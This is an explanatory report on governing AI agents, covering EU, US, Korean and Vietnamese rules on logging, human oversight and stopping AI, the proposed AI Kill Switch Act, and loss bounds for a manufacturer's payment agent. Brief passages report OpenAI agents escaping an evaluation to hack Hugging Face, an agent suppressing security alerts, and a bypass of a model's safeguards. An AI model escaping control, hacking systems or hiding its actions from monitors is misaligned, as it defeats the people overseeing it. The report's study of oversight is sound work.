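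The bill as first introduced in the Montana Legislature was much stronger. It would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to consider what disruption a full shutdown might cause and carry out a yearly test of a plan for running the facility without the AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes how legislators removed the shutdown requirement by amendment.

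The Act applies only to "critical" AI, which makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one, but it doesn't define a consequential decision. It also excludes cybersecurity tools, many systems that answer questions in ordinary language, and systems intended for narrow procedural tasks. A company could plausibly argue that an agent that only opens and closes one valve is performing a narrow procedural task, even if the valve controls a town's water.

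The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends having ways to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. But the deployer doesn't have to follow that advice. Montana isn't unusual in this respect. Perez finds that US state laws on AI impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but don't give anyone the power to stop a running system.

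| Rule or guidance | Binding? | May AI act without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC rules in Part 50 | Yes | No specific permission for AI; automatic protection may act alone |
| NRC's Part 53 | Yes | No specific permission for AI; an automated system may refuse power demands |
| NERC's standards | Yes | Certified people must fill the operating positions; automatic controls may act alone |
| OSHA's process-safety rule | Yes | No specific rule for AI; the employer must manage the change |
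| CISA's joint guidance | No | Advises limits on active control and against safety decisions by language models |
| Montana's Act | Yes | Yes, as far as this Act is concerned |

A utility that wants to use an agent under these rules could start with maintenance planning. Before a crew works on a power line, somebody has to list the switches to open, in order. An agent could draft the list from exported data, and conventional software could check that no step cuts off a hospital. The certified operator would then order each step, and the agent would have no connection to the switches. If the operator receives 30 such plans in a shift, however, the utility will also need to plant mistakes in the plans and measure how many the operator catches.

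## What laws written for AI require

Most of the rules for brokers, reactors and power grids predate AI agents, but the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties on logging, human oversight and stopping specifically for AI. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the EU changed it this summer. The most relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and the invoice agent isn't one.

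The Act divides these duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A company that builds its own agent can be both.

### Which agents count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers few of the jobs companies usually give to agents.

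| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes, though fraud detection is exempt |
| Assesses risk or sets prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Acts as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes |
| Makes a pumping station use less energy | Probably not |
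| Rates employees' performance | Yes |
| Pays suppliers, trades shares, writes software or answers customers' questions | Not normally |

The pumping station is a doubtful case because of a recent amendment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the regulation's introductory text, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation, efficiency or better performance don't qualify. An agent that adjusts pumps to save electricity could therefore fall outside the category, even if a bad adjustment could burst a pipe.

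A new task can also change an agent's status. The manufacturer's invoice agent would be on the list if it were used to decide which sole traders may buy on credit, because that means assessing individuals' creditworthiness, or to rate how quickly each clerk handles held payments. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people.

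For now, the manufacturer's main duty under the Act is to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, which previously required companies to ensure sufficient knowledge.

### Logs and how long to keep them

If a bank uses an agent to assess personal loan applications, Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use.

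The Act doesn't list the fields that the loan agent's log must contain. Article 12 also doesn't require a hash chain, an outside copy or an entry before each action, so a bank could perhaps comply with a log that its own administrator can rewrite.

The Act is more specific about logs for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a railway station with a database. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

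Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. For other deployers, six months may be too short if a problem is found only at the yearly audit.

The words "under their control" also matter when a vendor hosts the agent. The bank may have a record of each loan decision while the vendor has the only record of the tool calls behind it. The bank's contract should give it access to the vendor's logs.

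### Human oversight and the two-person check

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. They must also have a stop button, or something equivalent, that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

The deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to supervise the system, and must support them, according to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). These people don't have to approve every decision. Article 14 would allow a bank's agent to reject loan applications under supervision, for example, though data protection law limits fully automated decisions about people.

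As an exception, a deployer using remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check if they consider it disproportionate for police, migration, border control or asylum work, which are among the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

Article 14 sensibly requires the two people to verify the match separately. If the second person sees only the first person's "yes", the check could become as weak as one in which the maker and checker run on the same model. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of false matches that the pair must catch, so it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence that oversight works.

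### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus delayed their start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery will follow separate rules under the EU's machinery regulation, which the European Commission must update by August 2, 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated this October), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Companies trying to build a compliant log or stop function therefore have little official detail to follow.

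Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a loan-assessment system on the market in November 2027, it can keep supplying the same type and model after December without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether a series of small changes to the agent's instructions would. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

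### What the Act leaves open about stopping

When the duties do apply, several parties will be able to stop a high-risk system, or have to.

| Who | What they may or must do |
|---|---|
| The deployer's overseer | May interrupt the system |
| The deployer | Must suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may still create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| The provider | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |
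| The national market surveillance authority | May require correction, withdrawal or recall, usually within 15 working days at most |

Perez points out that no public authority has power over the stop button. An authority can disable a running system through a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling its use, but this is slow for an agent that can do damage within an afternoon.

The bank also has trouble getting evidence that it should stop the loan agent, because the provider writes the instructions and the deployer usually can't inspect the model. It may have to ask the provider whether there is a problem. If the bank suspends the agent, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority. Perez notes that the Act prescribes the order in which the parties inform one another, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

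The Act has no general rule on when a deployer may resume use, and it doesn't define a safe state. The bank could restart its agent the next morning if it no longer saw a risk. The bank would do better to write its own restart conditions and name a person who must approve the restart.

Responsibility can also move to a company with less technical control. If the bank puts its own name on a vendor's loan agent, or substantially modifies it, the bank takes on the provider's duties, even though the vendor may still run the model. The vendor would normally have to cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but the Act requires this help mainly so that the bank can prove compliance. The bank should therefore agree separately with the vendor on who will stop the model in an emergency and how quickly.

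### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements on stopping in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Perez counted powers to order a stop, duties to carry one out and duties to build in the ability to stop.

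Thirteen of the 40 laws are US state laws on companion chatbots, which have similar aims and no stop requirement. Counting them as one entry would change the proportion of laws with a stop requirement from seven out of 40 to seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, so it doesn't include the kill function for trading algorithms.

Even the seven often have little to do with a malfunctioning agent. California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-generated content. The Chinese measures mostly concern illegal content and the suspension of services. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it is operating. Vietnam's law divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers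 and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the state may require suspension or recall when necessary.

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has included an "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency may request one to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt the shutdown measures, so a company that has not adopted them could still receive such a request.

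Agencies also can't make the request over purely financial harm, such as a Korean company's invoice agent sending every payment to the wrong account. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation. It also provides for funding research into how to implement the older law's emergency shutdown.

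### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal law specifically lets the government stop a running AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would create that power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

The bill would cover companies that offer others a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The manufacturer would fall far below these thresholds, but its model supplier could easily meet them. Homeland Security would review the definitions every year.

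Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary would give the order through the director of CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and a system hiding its actions from monitoring. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its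 developer or operator didn't intend.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

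Supporters argue that the bill closes a gap. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law guarantees that the leading developers can shut down a system that is out of control. A legal duty would also make developers build and maintain a shutdown function before an emergency.

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill does name the official who decides, so the criticism applies better to its triggers. A loss-of-control scenario doesn't require any harm, so the case of the OpenAI agent that suppressed security alerts might qualify, and so might much smaller lapses. The response would have to be proportionate,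 but the Secretary would judge whether it was.

The bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack, the incident that made it urgent. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in an OpenAI evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped the controlled environment, but it would be better to settle this in the bill's text.

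TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how a shutdown could affect businesses that depend on a model. The bill only partly addresses this. Homeland Security would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but the bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident and does not mention harm to customers. It also sets no rule for when service may resume.

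The House referred the bill to its subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and the bill had not become law when Perez reviewed it in October. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### When a government stops the model

A government order to a developer works very differently from a company's decision to stop its own agent. The events of June 2026 showed that such an order can abruptly affect the developer's customers.

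Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It also gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

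The department used export-control powers, and the order remains unpublished. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

Few companies probably built much on Fable 5 in three days, but the next order could apply to a model that thousands have used for a year. If the manufacturer's invoice agent lost its model for the same period, clerks would have to process 12 working days of invoices by hand. At six minutes each, the 4,800 invoices would take 480 hours.

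| | The manufacturer stops its agent | A government orders the developer to stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | The payments, emails and runs that the manufacturer chooses | Every product that relies on the model |
| Who decides | Staff in accounts or treasury | An official whom the manufacturer may never deal with |
| Payments already in the queue | The hold keeps them back | They still leave at 16:00 |
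| Who decides on the restart | The finance director | The government and the developer |

A government stop therefore can't replace the manufacturer's own. It could even make wrong payments harder to find, if the manufacturer had planned to search the log with the same model.

The harness may also cause problems when the usual model is unavailable. Many harnesses can switch to another model, which lets invoice processing continue but might leave payments to a model that nobody at the manufacturer has tested. The finance director should approve a substitute in advance and have the IT engineer test it with the same permissions. If there is no approved substitute, the harness should leave new invoices in the inbox for the clerks.

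The Kill Switch Act might not have changed what happened in June. Bypassing a model's safeguards doesn't clearly fit any of the incidents the bill covers, so the government could still have used export controls. If the bill did apply, customers would have a right to notice where practicable, and the developer would have a defined route of appeal.

### No rule on roles as such

The EU AI Act doesn't require role-based permissions for agents. Its introductory text calls for built-in constraints that a system can't override, and its cybersecurity rules call for protection against unauthorised outsiders. A separate provision restricts access to sensitive personal data used to detect bias. A company could meet all of these with roles, attribute-based rules or something else.

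The Kill Switch Act doesn't mention roles either, and neither do the Korean and Vietnamese provisions that Perez reproduces. Montana's law requires only a risk management policy. Perez looked only for rules on stopping, so the survey could have missed a rule on permissions in one of the other instruments.

Firm duties to limit access come mostly from older rules for particular industries, such as NERC's standards for the power grid and the SEC's rule for brokers. Neither covers a manufacturer that uses an AI agent to process invoices. The EU AI Act does not stop the manufacturer from giving that agent the finance director's login, and the first objection would probably come from the company's auditor or bank.

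## Whether the three controls can replace human approval

AI law mostly lets the manufacturer decide whether anyone approves its agent's payments. If permissions, an emergency stop and a log can replace human approval, the accounts payable manager could stop reviewing invoices like the one for €14,300.

| | Permissions | Emergency stop | Transaction log | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before each action | Once a person or monitoring program notices a problem | During the action, though people read it later | Before the action |
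| What it decides | Whether this account may do this | Whether work continues | Nothing | Whether this action should go ahead |
| How fast it works | Milliseconds | Often seconds, but noticing the problem can take days | Milliseconds to write, hours or days to read | 16 to 39 seconds in a study by Hossain and colleagues, plus any wait |
| What it misses | Wrong actions that satisfy every rule | Effects past the commit point | Actions that bypass it | Whatever the approver doesn't see or check |
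| What evidence it leaves | The rule and the result | Who stopped what, and when | What the agent did and under whose authority | Who agreed, when and to what |
| Who answers for the result | Whoever set the limits | Whoever had the duty to stop the agent | Whoever keeps the log, but only for its accuracy | The approver, given enough time, information and freedom to refuse |

Only human approval requires someone to judge whether a particular action makes sense. Permissions check the action against rules that somebody wrote in advance, so they depend on how much that person foresaw.

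### The argument for replacement

The case for dropping approval of each action has three premises:

1. Approval exists to keep losses within what the organisation accepts and to make somebody responsible.
2. Permissions cap the loss, an emergency stop cuts it short, and a log establishes who was responsible.
3. These controls work at machine speed, while approval gets weaker as the number of actions grows.

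Having a person approve each action therefore adds little where the controls work. Somebody would still have to approve the agent, its limits and any changes to them, as trading firms do with their algorithms.

### Purposes beyond loss and responsibility

Auditors would recognise much of the first premise. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tells federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) that controls exist to reduce risk to a level that management accepts. But it also calls authorisation the principal means of ensuring that only valid transactions go ahead. A €900 payment to a supplier that doesn't exist is invalid, even if the organisation can easily afford it. Under GAO's standards, authorisation can be a signature or permissions attached to a login, and GAO suggests several levels of approval for riskier transactions.

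A broader objection is that people do things in automated decisions that the three controls do not. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to fill.

| Role | What the person is there for | Could the three controls do this for the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | Only where somebody has written a suitable rule |
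| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | Partly, but clerks still have to process the invoices |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | Partly, since the log supplies facts |
| Dignitary | To show respect for the people affected | No |
| Accountability | To answer for the result | Yes, if the company names somebody who answers for the limits |
| Stand-in | To show that something has been done about the risks | Yes |
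| Friction | To slow the system down | Yes, with a delay or a rate limit |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a job | No |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | No |

Michigan's system for detecting fraudulent benefit claims shows why the corrective role matters. An audit that Crootof and colleagues cite found that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong when it ran without human review, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. The reviewers clearly helped, but an error rate of 44% is still high enough that the process needs other safeguards as well.

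The other roles matter much less for supplier payments. A person refused a loan may reasonably want somebody to explain the decision, but nobody's dignity is at stake when software pays a bearings company's invoice. Friction, which slows decisions down, doesn't need a person either. Crootof and colleagues imagine a regulator requiring human sign-off on every share trade to slow the market, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect. The manufacturer's 16:00 queue already provides such a delay.

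Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to say what role a person should play before requiring one, because different roles need different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains the result must understand it but doesn't necessarily need to be able to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame, which they call a "liability sponge", needs no power. The manufacturer needs to know which of these roles its manager has before it can decide whether software can replace the manager.

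### What a cap leaves out

A cap limits the cost of a bad day but not how often bad days happen. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action as

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

where h is the chance of harm at each step and T is the number of steps. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a day with 400 payments has about a 33% chance of including at least one. A fraudster who takes €6,000 every week would never reach a daily limit, but would cost the manufacturer €312,000 a year. An approver might catch some of those payments. How many is an empirical question, and the results on reviewers so far are not encouraging.

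The same permission can also be riskier when given to an agent than to an employee. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that employees sometimes don't take an action they have permission to take, because it seems inappropriate or could get them fired. The threat of being fired doesn't deter an agent. Companies can build some of these restraints into software, but one of Shajari's examples is a rule that sends the action to a person for approval, so it still relies on the human approval that the three controls were supposed to replace.

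The log can show that the agent paid a haulier under the finance director's delegation, but not who should answer for the mistake. Human approval doesn't necessarily settle this any better. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) notes that failures are often outside the control of the person in the loop, and warns against making that person a scapegoat. OpenAI holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome. Dropping approval of individual payments could make responsibility clearer, because the finance director, who set the limits, could no longer blame a manager who clicked "approve".

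### Speed and volume

The claim about machine speed is true of permissions but only partly true of stops. After the faulty import of supplier bank accounts, 22 and a half hours passed between the first wrong payments and the call that revealed them, and a stop that takes effect in one second would not have shortened that delay.

People also have to maintain the controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that people could spend a great deal of time managing agents' permissions if companies keep their existing systems. Giving the approver's job to a second agent would save time, but the agenda considers two agents a weaker check than two people, for much the same reason that a maker and checker running on the same model are a weak check.

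It is hard to dispute that approval becomes less effective as the number of requests grows. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that software should treat repeated approvals as a possible sign of fatigue, not as evidence of what the user wants. The usual solution is to ask people to approve fewer actions. Anyone who proposes this accepts most of the case for replacing approval, since the other actions would go ahead without it.

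A narrower version of the argument seems right. Human approval of each action adds little if software limits the worst loss to a sum the company can afford and the approver's only role is to help prevent that loss. The manufacturer can work out whether the first condition holds.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose the manufacturer lets its agent pay some suppliers immediately, through a payment service that doesn't wait for 16:00. If the agent starts paying the wrong accounts, the most the company can lose is

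L = (c × r × d) + q

Here c is the cap per payment, r is the number of payments the service sends each minute, and d is the number of minutes until somebody notices the problem and stops the agent. The last term, q, is the value of payments the service has already accepted and will send even after the stop.

With a cap of €10,000, two payments a minute and a delay of 25 minutes, the first part comes to €500,000. If 30 payments are in transit, they add €300,000, for a total of €800,000.

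The manufacturer could try to stop the agent faster, or it could have the payment service enforce a daily total of €200,000.

| Arrangement | Sent before the stop | In transit | Most the company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 25 minutes | €500,000 | €300,000 | €800,000 |
| Stop after 5 minutes | €100,000 | €300,000 | €400,000 |
| Instant stop | €0 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Stop after 25 minutes, with a daily total of €200,000 | Counts towards the total | Counts towards the total | €200,000 |

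Even an instant stop leaves a larger possible loss than the daily limit, because it can't stop payments already in transit. For the limit to work, the service has to count each payment when it accepts it rather than when it sends the money. The limit should apply only to immediate payments, because the manufacturer normally pays out about €650,000 a day and a €200,000 limit on all payments would delay most of the money due to its suppliers.

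Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, found the same advantage in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would accept losses of up to $250,000 a day. A price alert then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. With a circuit breaker that halted the agents when losses reached the limit, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit if the breaker received information instantly and 2.2 times if the information came late. A shared budget that reserved money before each purchase stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. But it let through only 14% of the purchases in the rush, which would have been a problem for a company that needed to buy that day.

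A company can also recheck the agent's current authority just before each payment leaves, as Shajari proposes for queued trading orders. An instant stop would then leave much less money in transit.

### What the formula assumes

The cap and the rate have to be limits that software enforces, not figures based on the agent's usual behaviour. They also have to cover all the agents together, since ten agents that each make two payments a minute make 20 in total. Sub-agents should draw on the same total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a budget that the system updates before each action, so an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can do no more damage than the remaining budget allows.

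The most doubtful assumption is that the delay has an upper limit. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves a related result about a harness that counts violations and halts the agent when the count reaches B. If at most m actions can take effect between two checks of the count, the number of violations the harness can recognise never exceeds B + m − 1. With B = 3 and m = 10, this limit is 12.

For violations that the harness classes as legitimate, the limit depends on a separate monitor. If the monitor has probability δ of detecting each round that contains such a violation, the expected number of violations is at most m/δ. With m = 10 payments between checks and δ = 0.05, the limit is an expected 200 bad payments. A fraudulent payment that satisfies every rule belongs in this group, so the manufacturer shouldn't use the 25 minutes from its last rehearsal in the formula.

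The formula also assumes that the stop works and that a bad payment costs no more than its amount, so it leaves out the losses when a haulier stops delivering after a month without payment. But it may be too pessimistic in assuming that the bank recovers nothing. The daily total resets at midnight, so a fault that lasts past then can use up a second €200,000.

### A payment within limits to a fraudster's account

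A fraudster posing as the haulier writes to the supplier-data clerk, who changes the haulier's bank account without phoning to check. Ten working days later, the real haulier sends an invoice for €7,400. The invoice matches the order, the amount is under €10,000, and the rule that holds payments after a recent account change no longer applies.

Permissions therefore limit the size of this payment but don't prevent it. The emergency stop is no use until the haulier complains, perhaps a month later, and the log then shows who changed the account. Requiring a manager to approve the payment probably wouldn't prevent it either, because the manager would see a familiar name, a correct amount and a genuine order.

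Approval would work better at the earlier step, where a second person could ring the haulier before the new account takes effect. If three suppliers change accounts on a typical day and each call takes five minutes, 15 minutes of calls would protect all of the day's payments from this fraud. Reviewing every payment would take far longer and might still miss it.

### A disclosure that nobody can undo

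*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* treats the chance of recovering from a harmful action as the chance of detecting it multiplied by the chance of repairing the damage once it is detected. If the manufacturer notices 80% of wrong payments and gets the money back in half of those cases, it recovers from 40% of them. But if the agent emails one supplier a file that contains its rivals' prices, the disclosure can't be undone, so the chance of repair is close to zero. Better detection would hardly help, and an emergency stop could only prevent further emails.

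The best control here is a permission that stops the agent from reading the prices at all. OpenAI points out that approving an outgoing message doesn't undo the fact that the agent has read sensitive records, or block other ways those records could get out. If the agent needs the prices for its work, something has to check the file before the agent sends it.

That check needn't rely on a person alone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file, so the contents can be traced even when the file name looks harmless. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers used it to block actions, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5% for one agent. The study's human reviewers let a larger share through even with the best prompt, although they judged a different set of cases.

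Because the harm is so permanent, the remaining 5% is a good reason to require human approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lists releasing sensitive information outside the organisation and making high-value payments among the actions that should wait for human approval. If nobody answers, the system cancels the action or keeps holding it.

### A grid operation that is dangerous to interrupt

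Suppose a utility uses an agent to switch a town from power line A to line B so that a crew can repair line A. The two lines mustn't supply the town at the same time, so the agent has to disconnect A and connect B two seconds later. If somebody stops the agent between these steps, the town has no electricity.

The loss formula fails here because the stop itself causes the harm. Perez makes a similar point about railways, where halting one train affects others across the network. Permissions help only if they cover the whole sequence, for example by blocking the disconnection of A unless B is ready. A rule that checks each switch separately could allow the first step and block the second.

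Human approval is most useful in a case like this. Such operations are rare enough for an operator to study the whole plan before the first switch moves, and the operator may know that a storm is due or that line B has been unreliable all week. Grid rules already require a certified person in the operating position. But the operator should approve the sequence as a whole. If each switch needed separate approval, an operator called away after the first step would leave the town without power, and a system that holds unanswered requests would not restore it until someone responded. The software should also treat the two steps as one, so that an emergency stop takes effect either before both or after both.

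### A thousand small permitted actions

In Mohammadi's simulation, every purchase was within its agent's limits. With ten agents, the company's losses stayed within the $250,000 it would accept. With 50 agents, they averaged 2.4 times that amount, and with 1,000 agents, 48 times. A person approving the orders one at a time would have seen only sensible purchases of less than $50,000. Perez finds that existing legal institutions are also poor at stopping small harms before they add up.

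A shared running total catches this and also limits an attacker who splits a large transfer into small ones. In the simulation, individual limits let through an entire $1.5 million transfer in pieces, while the shared budget let through only $459,000, no matter how small the pieces were. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends watching the total across agents that share a model, because a vendor update could change how they all behave at once.

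People still have to set the total budget and decide what counts towards it. Mohammadi counted 52% of each purchase's value, a cautious estimate of what the company couldn't recover. Immediate bank payments are harder to recover, so the manufacturer should count their full value.

Some harms have no obvious unit on which to set a limit. If the invoice agent sent 1,000 polite emails asking suppliers for a discount, it would spend no money and might break no rule, but several suppliers could decide that the manufacturer was in financial trouble and start demanding payment in advance. A limit on emails would help if somebody had thought to set one. Without it, the head of purchasing is more likely to notice the pattern by reading a weekly sample of the emails than the accounts payable manager is by approving them one by one.
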